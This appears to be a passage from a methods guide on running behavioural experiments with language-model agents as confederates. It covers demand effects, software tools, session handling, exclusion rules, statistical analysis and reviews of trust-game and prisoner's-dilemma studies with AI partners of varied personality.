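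A researcher can't simply copy the persona that worked best, because it comes with other traits. Jones and Bergen told their models to be introverted young people who used slang, and that persona would be useless for a study of extraversion. Some trait settings may also seem more human than others. One judge who mistook Eliza for a person explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." If other people think the same way, a cold confederate will arouse less suspicion than a warm one, and a study comparing the two will also be comparing how human they seem.

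### Making the hypothesis harder to guess

The simplest precaution is to have each participant interact with only one version of the agent, so that they have no other version to compare it with. Someone who talks to a warm partner and then a cold one will almost certainly notice that warmth is being varied. But this between-participant design needs four times as many participants to estimate the difference equally precisely, if the amounts that a person sends to the two partners have a correlation of 0.5. It also does not prevent a label on the agent from revealing the topic.

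Moderate trait settings help for a similar reason. On the nine-level scale described earlier, comparing "a bit kind" with "kind" reveals less about the study's purpose than comparing "extremely unkind" with "extremely kind". But the effect will probably be smaller, and a study needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half the size.

Playing for real money should discourage people from acting out the hypothesis, because doing so costs them money, but the evidence is mixed. When de Quidt and colleagues told participants what result they expected or wanted, people playing for real money responded about as strongly as people making hypothetical choices. The stakes were small, about $1 in some of the games. In a ten-minute key-pressing task, however, participants paid per point responded less than a third as much to a request for more or less effort as those who weren't.

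Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought was going on. A direct question such as "Did you suspect that your partner was an AI?" may create the suspicion it is meant to measure, so it should come last:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the study seem odd?
3. How would you describe your partner?
4. Did you ever doubt what we told you about your partner? If so, when?
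5. Do you think your partner was a person or an AI, and how sure are you?

Participants in both conditions should get the same questions and answer each one before seeing the next. Even then, people who guess the purpose may keep quiet for fear of spoiling the study, and Orne noted that researchers who don't want to lose data have little reason to press them. Others may think of the hypothesis only when the first question makes them look for one. A correct guess also doesn't prove that the participant acted on it.

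### Bounding the effect

No precaution removes demand effects completely, so de Quidt and colleagues propose creating them on purpose to see how large they could be. The researcher tells some participants that they are expected to do more of something than they normally would, and tells others that they are expected to do less. If these instructions influence people at least as strongly as any hint in the ordinary study, then participants' behaviour without demand effects would lie between the two results.

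For a trust game with a warm and a cold AI confederate, the average amounts sent might be:

| | "We expect you to send less" | No instruction | "We expect you to send more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm partner** | $5.80 | $6.00 | $6.30 |
| **Cold partner** | $4.30 | $4.50 | $4.70 |

Without any instruction, warmth appears to add $1.50. Asking participants to send less to the warm partner and more to the cold one gives the lowest plausible effect, $5.80 − $4.70 = $1.10. The opposite requests give the highest, $6.30 − $4.30 = $2.00. Demand effects could therefore have changed the size of the result, but they couldn't have produced all of it.

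De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects in 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 online participants. Their weak instruction said that they expected participants to do more, or less, than normal, and their strong one asked participants to do so as a favor. On average, responses to the "more" and "less" versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations with the weak instruction and 0.6 with the strong one. The weak instruction had almost no effect on unpaid effort. Its largest effect, 0.29 standard deviations, was on receivers in the trust game, so researchers should take particular care when the AI confederate is the sender and the participant decides how much to return.

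The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researcher wants. To check how often this happens, de Quidt and colleagues had some participants play the same game twice, the second time with a strong instruction. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way. The bounds were similar to those from separate groups, so a researcher could add a second round to the end of a study instead of recruiting more people.

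It is harder to check whether the instructions are stronger than the study's own hints, because nobody can observe what participants would have done without any hints. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak instruction is enough for most experiments, and their results suggest that ordinary demand effects are modest. But none of their tasks involved a conversation with an AI. An exaggerated persona may reveal the hypothesis as clearly as the weak instruction does. The strong instruction would then be safer, but its bounds may be too wide to be useful. The bounds may also not cover participants who defect to make a point about AI rather than to please the researcher, because the instructions concern only what the researcher wants.

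## Running the sessions and analysing the data

Researchers need software to connect the language model to participants. Most online participants answer questions on a survey platform such as Qualtrics or play games in oTree, a program for economic experiments. Several research teams have written tools that add a language model to these platforms, and these tools differ in what they let a researcher fix, assign at random and record.

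### Choosing the software

The Python package alter_ego adds language models to oTree. It suits economic games because the prompt can include the payoffs and the other player's last choice, and the software can extract the agent's decision from a longer reply. Its developers used it to run a prisoner's dilemma between students and GPT-4.

Other tools work inside Qualtrics. Garvey and Blanchard designed LUCID ("LLM-Unified Confederate for Interactive Dialogue") specifically for AI confederates. It assigns participants to conditions, saves the transcripts and can repeat instructions to the model during a conversation without participants seeing them. Behrend and Landers released QUAIL (the "Qualtrics-AI Link"), which is open-source, to support the five uses of language models described earlier. DiSCoKit, which Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2026) built for experiments on how people react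 to an AI's mistakes, can change the agent's prompt partway through a conversation.

GPT for Researchers is probably the easiest tool to set up. *How to Capture and Study Conversations Between Research Participants and ChatGPT* (Kim, 2025) lists 12 settings, including the prompt, the temperature, the first message and a limit on how many messages a participant can send. None of them selects the model, though, and the data file holds only participant IDs, messages and times. A researcher who needs to report exactly which model participants talked to would be better off with another tool.

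Simple Chat gives participants the same chat window in Qualtrics, oTree and LimeSurvey, another survey platform. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) argues that differences between chat windows that researchers build themselves make studies harder to compare.

Pairit replaces the survey platform. According to Ju and Aral (2026), a single file specifies the whole experiment, from the consent page to the agent's prompt, so a reviewer can read the procedure in one place. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that runs Pairit and are still introducing it to outside laboratories.

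| Tool | Works with | Researcher can fix | Random assignment | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **alter_ego** | oTree | Model, temperature, prompts, game | Built in | Choices, conditions, details of replies |
| **LUCID** | Qualtrics | Prompts, hidden reminders | Built in | Full transcripts |
| **DiSCoKit** | Qualtrics and similar platforms | Model, prompt for each survey page | By the survey platform | Messages, times, conditions, active prompts |
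| **Simple Chat** | Qualtrics, oTree, LimeSurvey | Model, prompt, who speaks first | By the host platform | Transcripts, models, conditions |
| **GPT for Researchers** | Qualtrics | Prompt, temperature, labels, message limit | By the survey platform | Messages, times |
| **Pairit** | Its own website | Model, prompt, when the agent speaks, what it can do | Built in | Messages, model settings, prompts, raw output |

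oTree is the natural choice for a game in which a decision rule makes the moves, because it can calculate them while alter_ego or Simple Chat handles the conversation. LUCID or DiSCoKit is simpler for a conversation followed by a questionnaire. Pairit keeps the most complete record of the agent, but researchers have to run their studies on the company's platform.

### One session from start to finish

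Suppose a researcher uses Qualtrics and DiSCoKit to run a trust game with either a warm or a cold AI partner. Ana, a participant, opens a link and reads the consent form. Qualtrics gives her a random ID and assigns her to condition 3, the warm partner.

Naming a condition "3" is safer than naming it "warm", because some tools put the condition's name in the web address of the chat window, where participants could read it. The researcher should also run the warm and cold sessions over the same period. Becker and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change their models without announcing it. If all the warm sessions took place in the first week and all the cold ones in the second, an update between them would look like an effect of warmth. Pairit can keep the conditions balanced throughout by assigning people in blocks, for example two warm and two cold among every four arrivals.

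When Ana reaches the chat page, Qualtrics sends her ID and condition to the researcher's server, which selects the warm prompt. The model stores nothing between messages, so each time Ana writes, the server sends it the prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the model produces one reply. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), where people and AI agents designed advertisements together, each request also contained the time elapsed, the agent's earlier actions and a screenshot of the current picture.

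The researcher controls what information the agent has at every point, and can change its instructions between messages. In their experiment, Banks and colleagues gave participants five minutes to write a poem with an AI. When the time was up, the survey moved to a new page and the server switched to a prompt with instructions to refuse further help with the poem but continue to chat. A researcher could use the same method to make a friendly partner become unfriendly halfway through a game.

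Researchers also have to decide when the server shows each reply. In Simple Chat, a complete reply typically appears after about three seconds. The software can instead stream the text, showing each word as the model produces it. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend streaming because even modest delays frustrate people and make some leave. But messages from a human partner normally appear all at once, so replies from an agent presented as "another participant" shouldn't be streamed.

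Delays can also differ between conditions. Longer replies take longer to generate, so a warm agent that writes more will also answer more slowly. The researcher can prevent this by drawing every delay from the same range and holding back any reply that is ready early. Markowitz (2026) gives the example of two to four seconds in *Dyadic*, a platform for studying conversation. That may suit a partner labelled as an AI, but few people could read a message and type 20 words in four seconds. For a partner presented as human, Becker and colleagues' software can add a delay that imitates human typing speed. Longer messages will then arrive more slowly, so both agents also need the same word limit.

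After the chat, Ana decides how much of her $10 to send, answers the questions about her partner and reads the debriefing. The server has saved each message with its time, her ID and her condition, and the researcher uses the ID to match the transcript with her survey answers.

### When something goes wrong

If too many participants take part at once, a study can exceed the limits on its account with the model provider. According to Becker and colleagues, a new OpenAI account could initially send GPT-5 up to 500 requests and 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per minute. Studies usually reach the token limit first, because every request repeats the prompt and the conversation. If each request is 5,000 tokens long, the account can produce 100 replies a minute, enough for 50 participants to get two each. Any other participants would see long delays or no reply. The researcher can avoid this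 by inviting people in small groups, and should also have the software retry failed requests automatically.

Some sessions will still fail. Pairit can send stranded participants to another page, such as an exit survey, and pay them in full. The researcher should use the same procedure in every condition and record each failure, including how long the participant waited.

Agents also sometimes fail to follow their instructions. In Banks and colleagues' experiment, the AI was supposed to spoil one pair of lines in each poem by inserting Japanese words. It failed in one of 15 test sessions and 16 of 218 real ones, about 7% in each case. The close match was partly luck, because one failure in 15 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 30%. Researchers who need to know the failure rate beforehand would need far more than 15 test sessions.

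Participants cause many of these departures by writing something unexpected. In *New Tools, New Rules*, Blanchard, Duani and colleagues (2025) used Garvey and Blanchard's software to interview 503 people about buying fruit and vegetables. They warn that if someone mentions shopping for electronics instead, the model may follow the new topic. Their solution is a reinforcement prompt, a short reminder that the software adds to the participant's message before sending it to the model.

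Reminders may also help to keep a trait from fading over a long conversation. They become part of the trait setting, so the warm and cold versions should be equally long and appear equally often. Conversations will still vary, even with reminders. When Blanchard and colleagues gave the same opening answer in two interviews, one reply went straight to a follow-up question and the other began by thanking the participant.

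Harmful replies need a quicker response. Simple Chat has no safety filter of its own and relies on the model provider. In Dyadic, a researcher can watch conversations live and insert a message. Live monitoring protects participants, but it also brings back a person who may know the hypothesis and could intervene more readily when the agent is cold. A written rule for when to step in reduces this risk. If someone stops a conversation, the participant should still get the final questions and a debriefing, and the session should stay in the data if the participant agrees.

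### Deciding which sessions to exclude

Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording the rules for excluding participants when the AI fails to respond or breaks character. Setting these rules in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever exclusions improve their results. As with refusals, though, excluding sessions in which the agent broke character could still bias the results, because a cold agent will probably break character more often than a warm one.

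A safer rule is to exclude a session only if the chat failed before the agent's first message appeared. The participant hasn't yet reacted to the partner, so losing the session is unlikely to make the two groups differ. The researcher should keep sessions that failed later in the main analysis and report how many there were in each condition.

People who leave before deciding how much money to send are harder to handle because they have no result to analyse, but the researcher can work out how much they could change the result. Suppose 200 people meet each partner. In the warm condition, everyone finishes and sends $6.00 on average. In the cold condition, 10 people leave and the other 190 send $4.50 on average. The cold average for all 200 would be $4.28 if the missing 10 had all sent nothing, and $4.78 if they had all sent the full $10. The effect of warmth is therefore between about $1.22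 and $1.72, compared with $1.50 among those who finished. With 50 people missing, the range would be too wide to be useful.

### Participants who use AI to answer

An online participant can paste the agent's messages into a chatbot and send back its replies. The transcript then records an exchange between two language models, which may look like an unusually thoughtful conversation. In a game for money, participants also have an incentive to ask a chatbot how to play.

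How much chatbot use changes the results depends on what participants delegate. If 20% let a chatbot decide how much to send, and the chatbot sends the same amount however warm the partner is, a $1.50 effect of warmth shrinks to $1.20. If the chatbot sends more to warm partners, the effect could stay the same or grow, but part of it would come from the chatbot's behaviour rather than the participants'.

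Becker and colleagues' software can block copying and pasting, which makes cheating more tedious, but participants can still retype a chatbot's answer, and an AI agent that operates the browser could type it for them. Dyadic records typing, mouse clicks and how long people take to answer. A polished 80-word message with almost no recorded typing is suspicious, although the participant may have dictated it or written it elsewhere.

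Writing style is weaker evidence, because judges in Turing tests often misread it. Researchers probably shouldn't remove suspected AI users from the main analysis, because people with a cold partner may have more reason to let a chatbot reply for them. Researchers can instead ask all participants at the end whether they used AI, promise that the answer won't affect their pay, and report the results with and without those who say they did. If a study must rule out all AI use, the surest method is to run it in a laboratory on computers with no other programs open.

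### How many confederates a study really has

Human confederates create a statistical problem that is easy to overlook. Suppose a study has four of them, two warm and two cold, and each meets 50 participants. People who met the same confederate responded to the same face, voice and habits, so their results are somewhat alike. The usual formulas nevertheless treat all 200 participants as independent.

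The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from which confederate people met. If it is 0.05 and each confederate meets m participants, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formulas suggest by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05 = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

The 200 participants therefore provide only as much information as 200 ÷ 3.45, or about 58, independent ones. Recruiting more people to meet the same four confederates barely helps, since 2,000 participants would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and no number could be equivalent to more than 80. Adding confederates helps much more, as does having each one play both the warm and the cold part, so that their other characteristics affect both conditions equally.

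A study with one prompt per condition has a sample of one warm AI confederate and one cold one, however many people talk to them. The researcher wants to learn about warmth, but the prompt is only one of many ways to write a warm partner. Another researcher's version might ask more questions or make more jokes, and participants might cooperate more or less with it.

Suppose each participant makes a single choice to cooperate or defect. The standard error of the difference between the two conditions, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, is

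standard error = √[2 × (s²/n + b²/k)]

Here n is the number of participants per condition, k is the number of prompts per condition, s is the standard deviation of participants' choices within a prompt, and b is the standard deviation of the average result across prompts. Suppose n = 200 and s = 0.5, which is about right when half of people cooperate. Suppose also that b = 0.05, meaning that cooperation typically varies by about 5 percentage points between equally valid versions of the same prompt.

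| | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignoring prompts** | √[2 × 0.00125] | 0.050 |
| **One prompt per condition** | √[2 × (0.00125 + 0.0025)] | 0.087 |
| **Ten prompts per condition** | √[2 × (0.00125 + 0.00025)] | 0.055 |

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. Suppose people cooperate 12 percentage points more with the warm partner. With one prompt per condition, that difference is 2.4 standard errors if the researcher ignores variation between prompts, but only 1.4 if the calculation includes it. With ten prompts per condition and the same total number of participants, the difference is 2.2 standard errors when the calculation includes that variation.

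The standard error of 0.050 is correct for the narrower question of whether people treat these two particular agents differently, but it is too small for a claim about warm and cold partners in general. With one prompt per condition, the standard error for the general claim never falls below 0.071, however many participants take part. The researcher also can't estimate b from such a study, because it can't distinguish a difference between wordings from a difference between warm and cold. The value of 0.05 for b would have to come from a pilot or from someone else's experiment.

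With ten prompts per condition, each prompt gets 20 participants. The simplest analysis takes the average for each prompt and compares the ten warm averages with the ten cold ones. Every prompt has to pass the checks described earlier, which is more work, but language models can help to write them. Blanchard and colleagues suggest using a model to produce dozens of versions of a manipulation. Ten light paraphrases from one model may share the same quirks, however, and would then make b look smaller than it is. Prompts from several writers, or prompts that express warmth in different ways, would be a better sample. (All of them still run on one language model, which is a sample of one too.)

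If Ana plays ten rounds of a repeated game, her choices all depend on how cooperative she is, so they provide less information than one choice from each of ten participants. A researcher can account for this by using her average over the ten rounds as a single result.

### Analysing by assigned trait setting

The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the warm agent with everyone assigned to the cold one, whatever the agents actually said. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and only this comparison keeps them that way.

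If an agent was set to be warm, it is usually better to count the conversation as "warm" even if the agent was curt throughout. The agent may have been curt because the participant was rude, and rude people may send less money to anyone. Moving that conversation to the cold group would move a rude person there too. Leaving it in the warm group keeps the groups comparable but makes the effect look slightly too small. If 7% of agents ignore their trait setting, as in Banks and colleagues' study, and those sessions show no effect at all, a true effect of $1.00 will appear as $0.93.

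Adjusting for what the agent said can bias the result, just as adjusting for its moves did in the earlier example. Suppose the warm agent writes more than the cold one, and a researcher tries to remove the effect of length by comparing only participants whose agents wrote equally long messages. Half of the 200 participants in each condition are talkative and send $7 to any partner. The others are quiet and send $5 to any partner. Warmth therefore has no effect at all, and both conditions average $6. The agents write more to talkative people:

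| | Agent wrote long messages | Agent wrote short messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm agent** | 100 talkative, 50 quiet: $6.33 | 50 quiet: $5.00 |
| **Cold agent** | 50 talkative: $7.00 | 50 talkative, 100 quiet: $5.67 |

In both columns, people seem to send $0.67 less to the warm agent. This false effect arises because the cold agent writes long messages only to talkative people, while the warm agent also writes them to some quiet ones. Controlling for message length in a regression would produce the same false effect.

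Researchers can safely adjust for anything measured before the chat, because the agent can't have influenced it. If they ask participants beforehand how much they generally trust people, and the answers correlate at 0.5 with the amounts participants send, adjusting for the answers removes a quarter of the variance in the amounts sent.

The transcripts are still useful for checking how the agents behaved and for explaining unexpected results. Researchers often have a language model score them for qualities such as friendliness. Blanchard and colleagues advise sending each conversation to the model separately, so that one doesn't influence another's score. They also warn that because a model can rescore a whole dataset in seconds, researchers may be tempted to adjust the instructions until the scores support their hypothesis. For qualities that an outside observer could judge, such as tone,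 they recommend publicly registering the final instructions, then collecting ratings from human judges to compare with the model's scores.

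## What experiments on trust and cooperation have found

Several experiments have shown that people treat an AI partner differently depending on the character it plays. Few of them show which part of the character matters, because the prompts usually changed both what the agent did and how it talked.

### Agents that choose their own moves

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model with the right persona could get people to cooperate with it as much as they do with each other. In spring 2024, 1,152 students at five Chinese universities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages. If both cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 80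 and the cooperator 10. The points were worth money, and students took home 63 yuan on average.

A quarter of the students played with each other. The rest played with GPT-4, and a short paragraph in its prompt gave it one of three personas:

- The cooperative agent wanted both players to earn as much as possible and cared about its partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
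- The fair agent also wanted to maximise its own payoff, but it cared about fairness and about its partner, though less than about itself.

The rest of the prompt was the same for all three. It limited messages to 20 words and took the model through the payoffs step by step, without telling it to cooperate or defect.

The researchers truthfully told half the students whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". They told the other half only that they would play with "intelligent machines or humans". This made eight groups of 144.

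Among the students who knew what their partners were, those with fair agents cooperated about as much as those with human partners. Students with cooperative agents cooperated about half a standard deviation less, and students with selfish agents about one standard deviation less. These differences could reflect how the partners behaved or what the students knew about them. In the other half of the study, all four groups had the same information, so only the partners' behaviour differed, and the pattern was much the same.

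Students cooperated 0.11 standard deviations less with fair agents than with people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With groups of 144, a 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.30 standard deviations less to 0.08 more, so students may still cooperate slightly less with fair agents than with people.

Cooperative, fair and selfish agents all often agreed with students that both would cooperate, but fair agents did so most often, and more often than pairs of students did. Cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, fair agents occasionally broke them, and selfish agents broke them frequently. Experts who read the models' reasoning judged that fair agents broke promises mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with an unequal result. Students also broke promises, but less often to fair agents than to cooperative or selfish ones.

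It may seem odd that people cooperated less with the agents that always cooperated. Defecting earned a student 10 points more if the partner cooperated and 30 points more if the partner defected. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected gain from defecting is

10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p

Betraying a partner gains a student the least, 10 points, when that partner always cooperates. The gain is 14 points when the partner cooperates 80% of the time. Students had slightly less to gain from betraying a cooperative agent than a fair one, yet they betrayed the cooperative one more often, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

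Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded because they behaved like people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. Students also seemed to think that cooperating with fair agents was the normal thing to do. When they could win a bonus by guessing how often other students in their group had cooperated, they guessed highest in the groups with fair agents, above even the groups with human partners. In the groups with cooperative agents, the guesses split between high and low. Students rated the cooperative agents' messages higher than the fair agents', so better writing doesn't seem to explain the fair agents' success.

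A further analysis suggests that a few broken promises may increase cooperation. Across all three kinds of agent, students cooperated most when agents broke promises occasionally, and less when they broke them never or often. But the researchers didn't assign the rate of promise-breaking. Each agent could see the results of its earlier rounds with other students, so it may have broken promises because those students had betrayed it. The agents that broke promises occasionally were mostly the fair ones, whose messages also differed from those of the other agents. A researcher could test the idea more rigorously by giving all the agents the same persona and having a program break 0%, 10% or 30% of their promises at random.

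Students' ratings of their partners didn't match their behaviour. They rated both the fair agents and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. For fair agents, the difference in trustworthiness was more than one standard deviation. From the ratings alone, students would have seemed to favour the agents, but they cooperated no more with fair agents than with people, and less with cooperative agents.

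The same persona prompt also produced different behavior depending on the model. In separate simulated games, where agents played only against others running on the same model, GPT-4 agents with the fair persona generally cooperated more and broke fewer promises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with that persona.

### Five personalities in a repeated game

Wang and colleagues' students never met the same partner twice, so they had no reason to fear retaliation or build up trust. In *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had 42 students at a Chinese university play six rounds with each of five agents, in random order. The students could talk to the agent by voice or text before every choice. The dataset is called Personality-1260, after its 1,260 rounds (42 × 5 × 6).

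In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2025) originally aimed to infer students' personalities from how they behaved with different partners. Each partner was a GPT-4o agent with one Big Five trait set to "extremely high", using adjectives like those in Serapio-García and colleagues' method. A story cast the partner as a mysterious cowboy in a restaurant and encouraged students to act on their true thoughts. The screen hid the scores and the number of rounds, and students received $10 for taking part.

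Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, later analysed the choices:

| Agent's main trait | How often the agent cooperated | How often students cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness** | 89.3% | 72.2% |
| **Openness or conscientiousness** | about 80% | about 65% |
| **Extraversion** | 72.2% | 56.0% |
| **Neuroticism** | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Students cooperated about 16 percentage points more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one (95% confidence interval 7 to 26). None of the other nine comparisons between agents was significant after correction for multiple tests. Students also kept their word more often with the agreeable agent (82% of the time) than with the extraverted one (68%).

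But the agreeable agent itself cooperated 17 points more than the extraverted one, so nobody can tell how much the students were responding to the agent's manner and how much they were reciprocating its moves. Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies vary an agent's language and its decisions separately.

The agents' moves can't fully explain how much the students cooperated. The neurotic agent cooperated least, yet students cooperated with it somewhat more than with the extraverted agent. In one published conversation, the neurotic agent said it would try to trust the student, then defected. It apologised, explained that it had been too anxious, asked to try again, and defected a second time. The student cooperated throughout. People may forgive a defection more readily when it seems to come from fear than when it seems to come from greed, although a single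 conversation is only an illustration.

The prompts told each agent to show its trait in its decisions as well as its conversation, and they described the agreeable agent as cooperative, generous and trusting, among other things. This made it almost certain that the agents' moves and way of talking would change together. The agents also adapted to each student by reflecting after every round on what had happened, in keeping with their assigned personality, and planning what to do next. An agreeable agent could therefore become less generous if its partner kept defecting, and a neurotic one could become more anxious.

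The conversations also differed in content. In one game, the agreeable agent and a student both said they loved *The Little Prince*, and the agent said it was happy to be the student's friend. Shared tastes could increase cooperation whether or not a partner is agreeable.

The study compared an extremely agreeable agent with an extremely extraverted one, rather than with one low in agreeableness, so the 16-point difference could mean that agreeableness encourages cooperation, that extraversion discourages it, or both. Three experts who didn't know the settings rated the agents between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 on their intended traits, which confirms that the agents showed those traits but doesn't rule out other differences between them.

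The payoffs make the results hard to compare with those of other studies. Players earned 2 points each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0. This isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner defects gets nothing either way. Cooperating could lose a player at most one point. That may be partly why students broke only about a quarter of their promises to cooperate, whereas people in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke more than half of their agreements with agents. Having to face the same partner again probably also encouraged students to keep their word.

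This dataset also gives a reason to run such studies with people instead of simulated participants. Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave eight language models both players' earlier choices and the conversation so far, and asked them to predict the student's next choice. In the rounds tested, students cooperated 16 points more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but the models predicted a difference of about one point.

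### Whether the best partner depends on the person

An agent's personality may affect different people differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that students cooperated slightly more with agents whose main trait they shared. Cooperation rose by 3 percentage points for each standard deviation higher a student scored on the trait. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 6, and the analysis was exploratory, so the effect may not be real.

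Ju and Aral studied the same question on a much larger scale in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (PNAS, 2026). In their experiment, 1,258 people in the United States each worked with a GPT-4o agent for 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank. Participants first answered ten questions about their personality. The software then set each of the agent's Big Five traits to high or low at random, which gave 32 possible personalities. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until they had finished.

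This design avoids one problem with the Personality-1260 data, because it compares high and low levels of the same trait. The other four traits were equally likely to be high or low in both groups, so their assigned levels average out. (This doesn't prevent trait spillover.)

Ju and Aral estimated two kinds of effect. A main effect is the average difference that one of the agent's traits makes across all participants. A pairing effect is how much that difference depends on a trait of the participant. Suppose a conscientious agent improves the advertisements of the least extraverted people by 0.2 points and worsens those of the most extraverted people by 0.4. If half the participants are of each kind, the main effect is

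(0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.1

and the pairing effect is

−0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6

An agent's trait can therefore have almost no main effect and still matter a great deal to some people.

Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 finished advertisements on their text, their images and how likely they would be to click. The main effects that stood out were on the text, which extraverted agents improved and conscientious agents made worse.

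Five human traits and five agent traits gave 25 pairings to test for each outcome. If no pairing had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Ju and Aral tested the pairings on four measures of advertisement quality, which makes 100 tests. They corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

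Several pairings remained significant. The largest effect was for extraverted people with conscientious agents, whose advertisements scored 0.39 standard deviations lower, or just under 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The next largest were for conscientious people with agreeable agents (0.29 lower) and neurotic people with conscientious agents (0.26 lower). None of these follows an obvious rule, such as similar personalities working well together. The software randomly assigned the agents' traits but not the people's, so the results can't show that extraversion itself makes conscientious agents a poor match. Extraverted people may also differ from others in age, occupation or experience with AI.

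The measure closest to trust was a set of 35 questions that participants answered after the task about how well they had communicated, supported each other and worked as a team. None of the 25 pairings had a significant effect on these answers after correction. The largest estimated effects on the social side of teamwork were about 0.2 standard deviations, too small for the study to detect reliably.

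The agents' traits may also have been hard to notice. Ju and Aral checked the messages for signs of each trait, such as exclamation marks for extraversion and asking permission for agreeableness. The high and low settings differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on these signs. A randomly chosen "high" agent would show more signs of the trait than a randomly chosen "low" agent only about 54% of the time. The effects on the advertisements were larger, which suggests that the prompts also changed something the checks didn't measure. In the three strongest pairings, agents with the high setting pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more, according to a language model's labels of the chats.

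A more basic problem is that the agents also worked on the advertisements. They could rewrite the headline and choose or generate images. If conscientious agents wrote duller headlines, the text would get worse even if participants behaved as they would with any other partner. This doesn't matter in a study of how to build good AI colleagues, but it does when the agent is a confederate, because the researcher wants to measure the participant's response and has partly measured the agent's work.

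### Warmth, competence and ratings of trust

Psychologists often describe first impressions in terms of warmth and competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 participants talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 whose prompts set each of these traits to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each participant talked to all nine versions and rated them on seven-point scales. Another 57 participants did the same with versions that varied in cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI, and the topics ranged from biology to relationship advice.

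The chatbot's competence affected trust much more than its warmth did. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.60. Most of each increase came from the step from minimal to medium. Going from medium to maximal added only 0.34 points for competence and almost nothing for warmth. The minimal settings may simply have produced unusually bad chatbots.

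However, competence prompts also made the agent seem warmer, and warmth prompts made it seem a little more competent. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when each trait went from minimal to maximal:

| Trait in the prompt | Trust | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warmth** | +0.60 | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| **Competence** | +2.31 | +0.86 | +2.97 |
| **Cognitive empathy** | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.80 |
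| **Affective empathy** | No significant effect | +1.31 | −0.25 (not significant) |

A rough calculation shows how much this spillover could matter. Suppose each point of perceived warmth adds a points of trust, each point of perceived competence adds b points, and nothing else affects trust. The first two rows then give

2.83a + 0.40b = 0.60

0.86a + 2.97b = 2.31

The solution is a ≈ 0.11 and b ≈ 0.75. The competence prompts' effect on perceived warmth would then account for only about 0.09 points of their 2.31-point effect on trust. The warmth prompts changed perceived competence much less, but competence affects trust so strongly that this change would account for about half of their 0.60-point effect. Kadambi and colleagues' finding about competence therefore looks fairly reliable, but the true effect of warmth on trust may be about half as large as it seems.

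The same numbers fit the other two rows reasonably well. They predict that cognitive empathy prompts would add about 0.63 points of trust (the actual increase was 0.50) and that affective empathy prompts would barely change it. The cognitive empathy prompts may therefore have increased trust mainly by making the agent seem more competent. They raised ratings of competence by 0.80 points but ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31, less than the 0.46 from the affective empathy prompts.

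This calculation can't establish causation. People who trust an agent for some other reason may rate it higher on everything, including competence. Participants also met every version of the agent, which makes demand effects more likely. The calculation also relies on ratings, which were misleading about the direction of the effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. People who call a biology chatbot trustworthy may mean that its answers are correct, rather than that they would trust it with money.

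There was a similar gap between ratings and behaviour in an experiment with a robot that was either agreeable or rude. In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) had 63 people play a drawing game with a humanoid robot, which was introduced as an art teacher and spoke using Vicuna, an open language model. In each of 12 rounds, the participant had 30 seconds to draw an object and earned a point if the robot guessed it. The agreeable version of the robot was friendly and encouraging, while the rude version made snide remarks.

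Participants rated the agreeable robot 3.8 out of 5 for likeability and the rude one 2.5. But they didn't report feeling significantly more motivated by the agreeable robot, and their scores were similar, at 6.6 correct guesses with the agreeable robot and 6.4 with the rude one. The standard deviation of the scores was about 2, so a difference of up to about one guess in either direction could have gone undetected.

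A separate image-recognition program, rather than the language model, made the final guess in both conditions, so the rude robot recognised a given drawing exactly as well as the friendly one. This is a useful way to stop a personality prompt from changing an agent's ability. It also left the robot's personality little chance to affect the score, which could change only if participants drew more clearly for one robot than the other.

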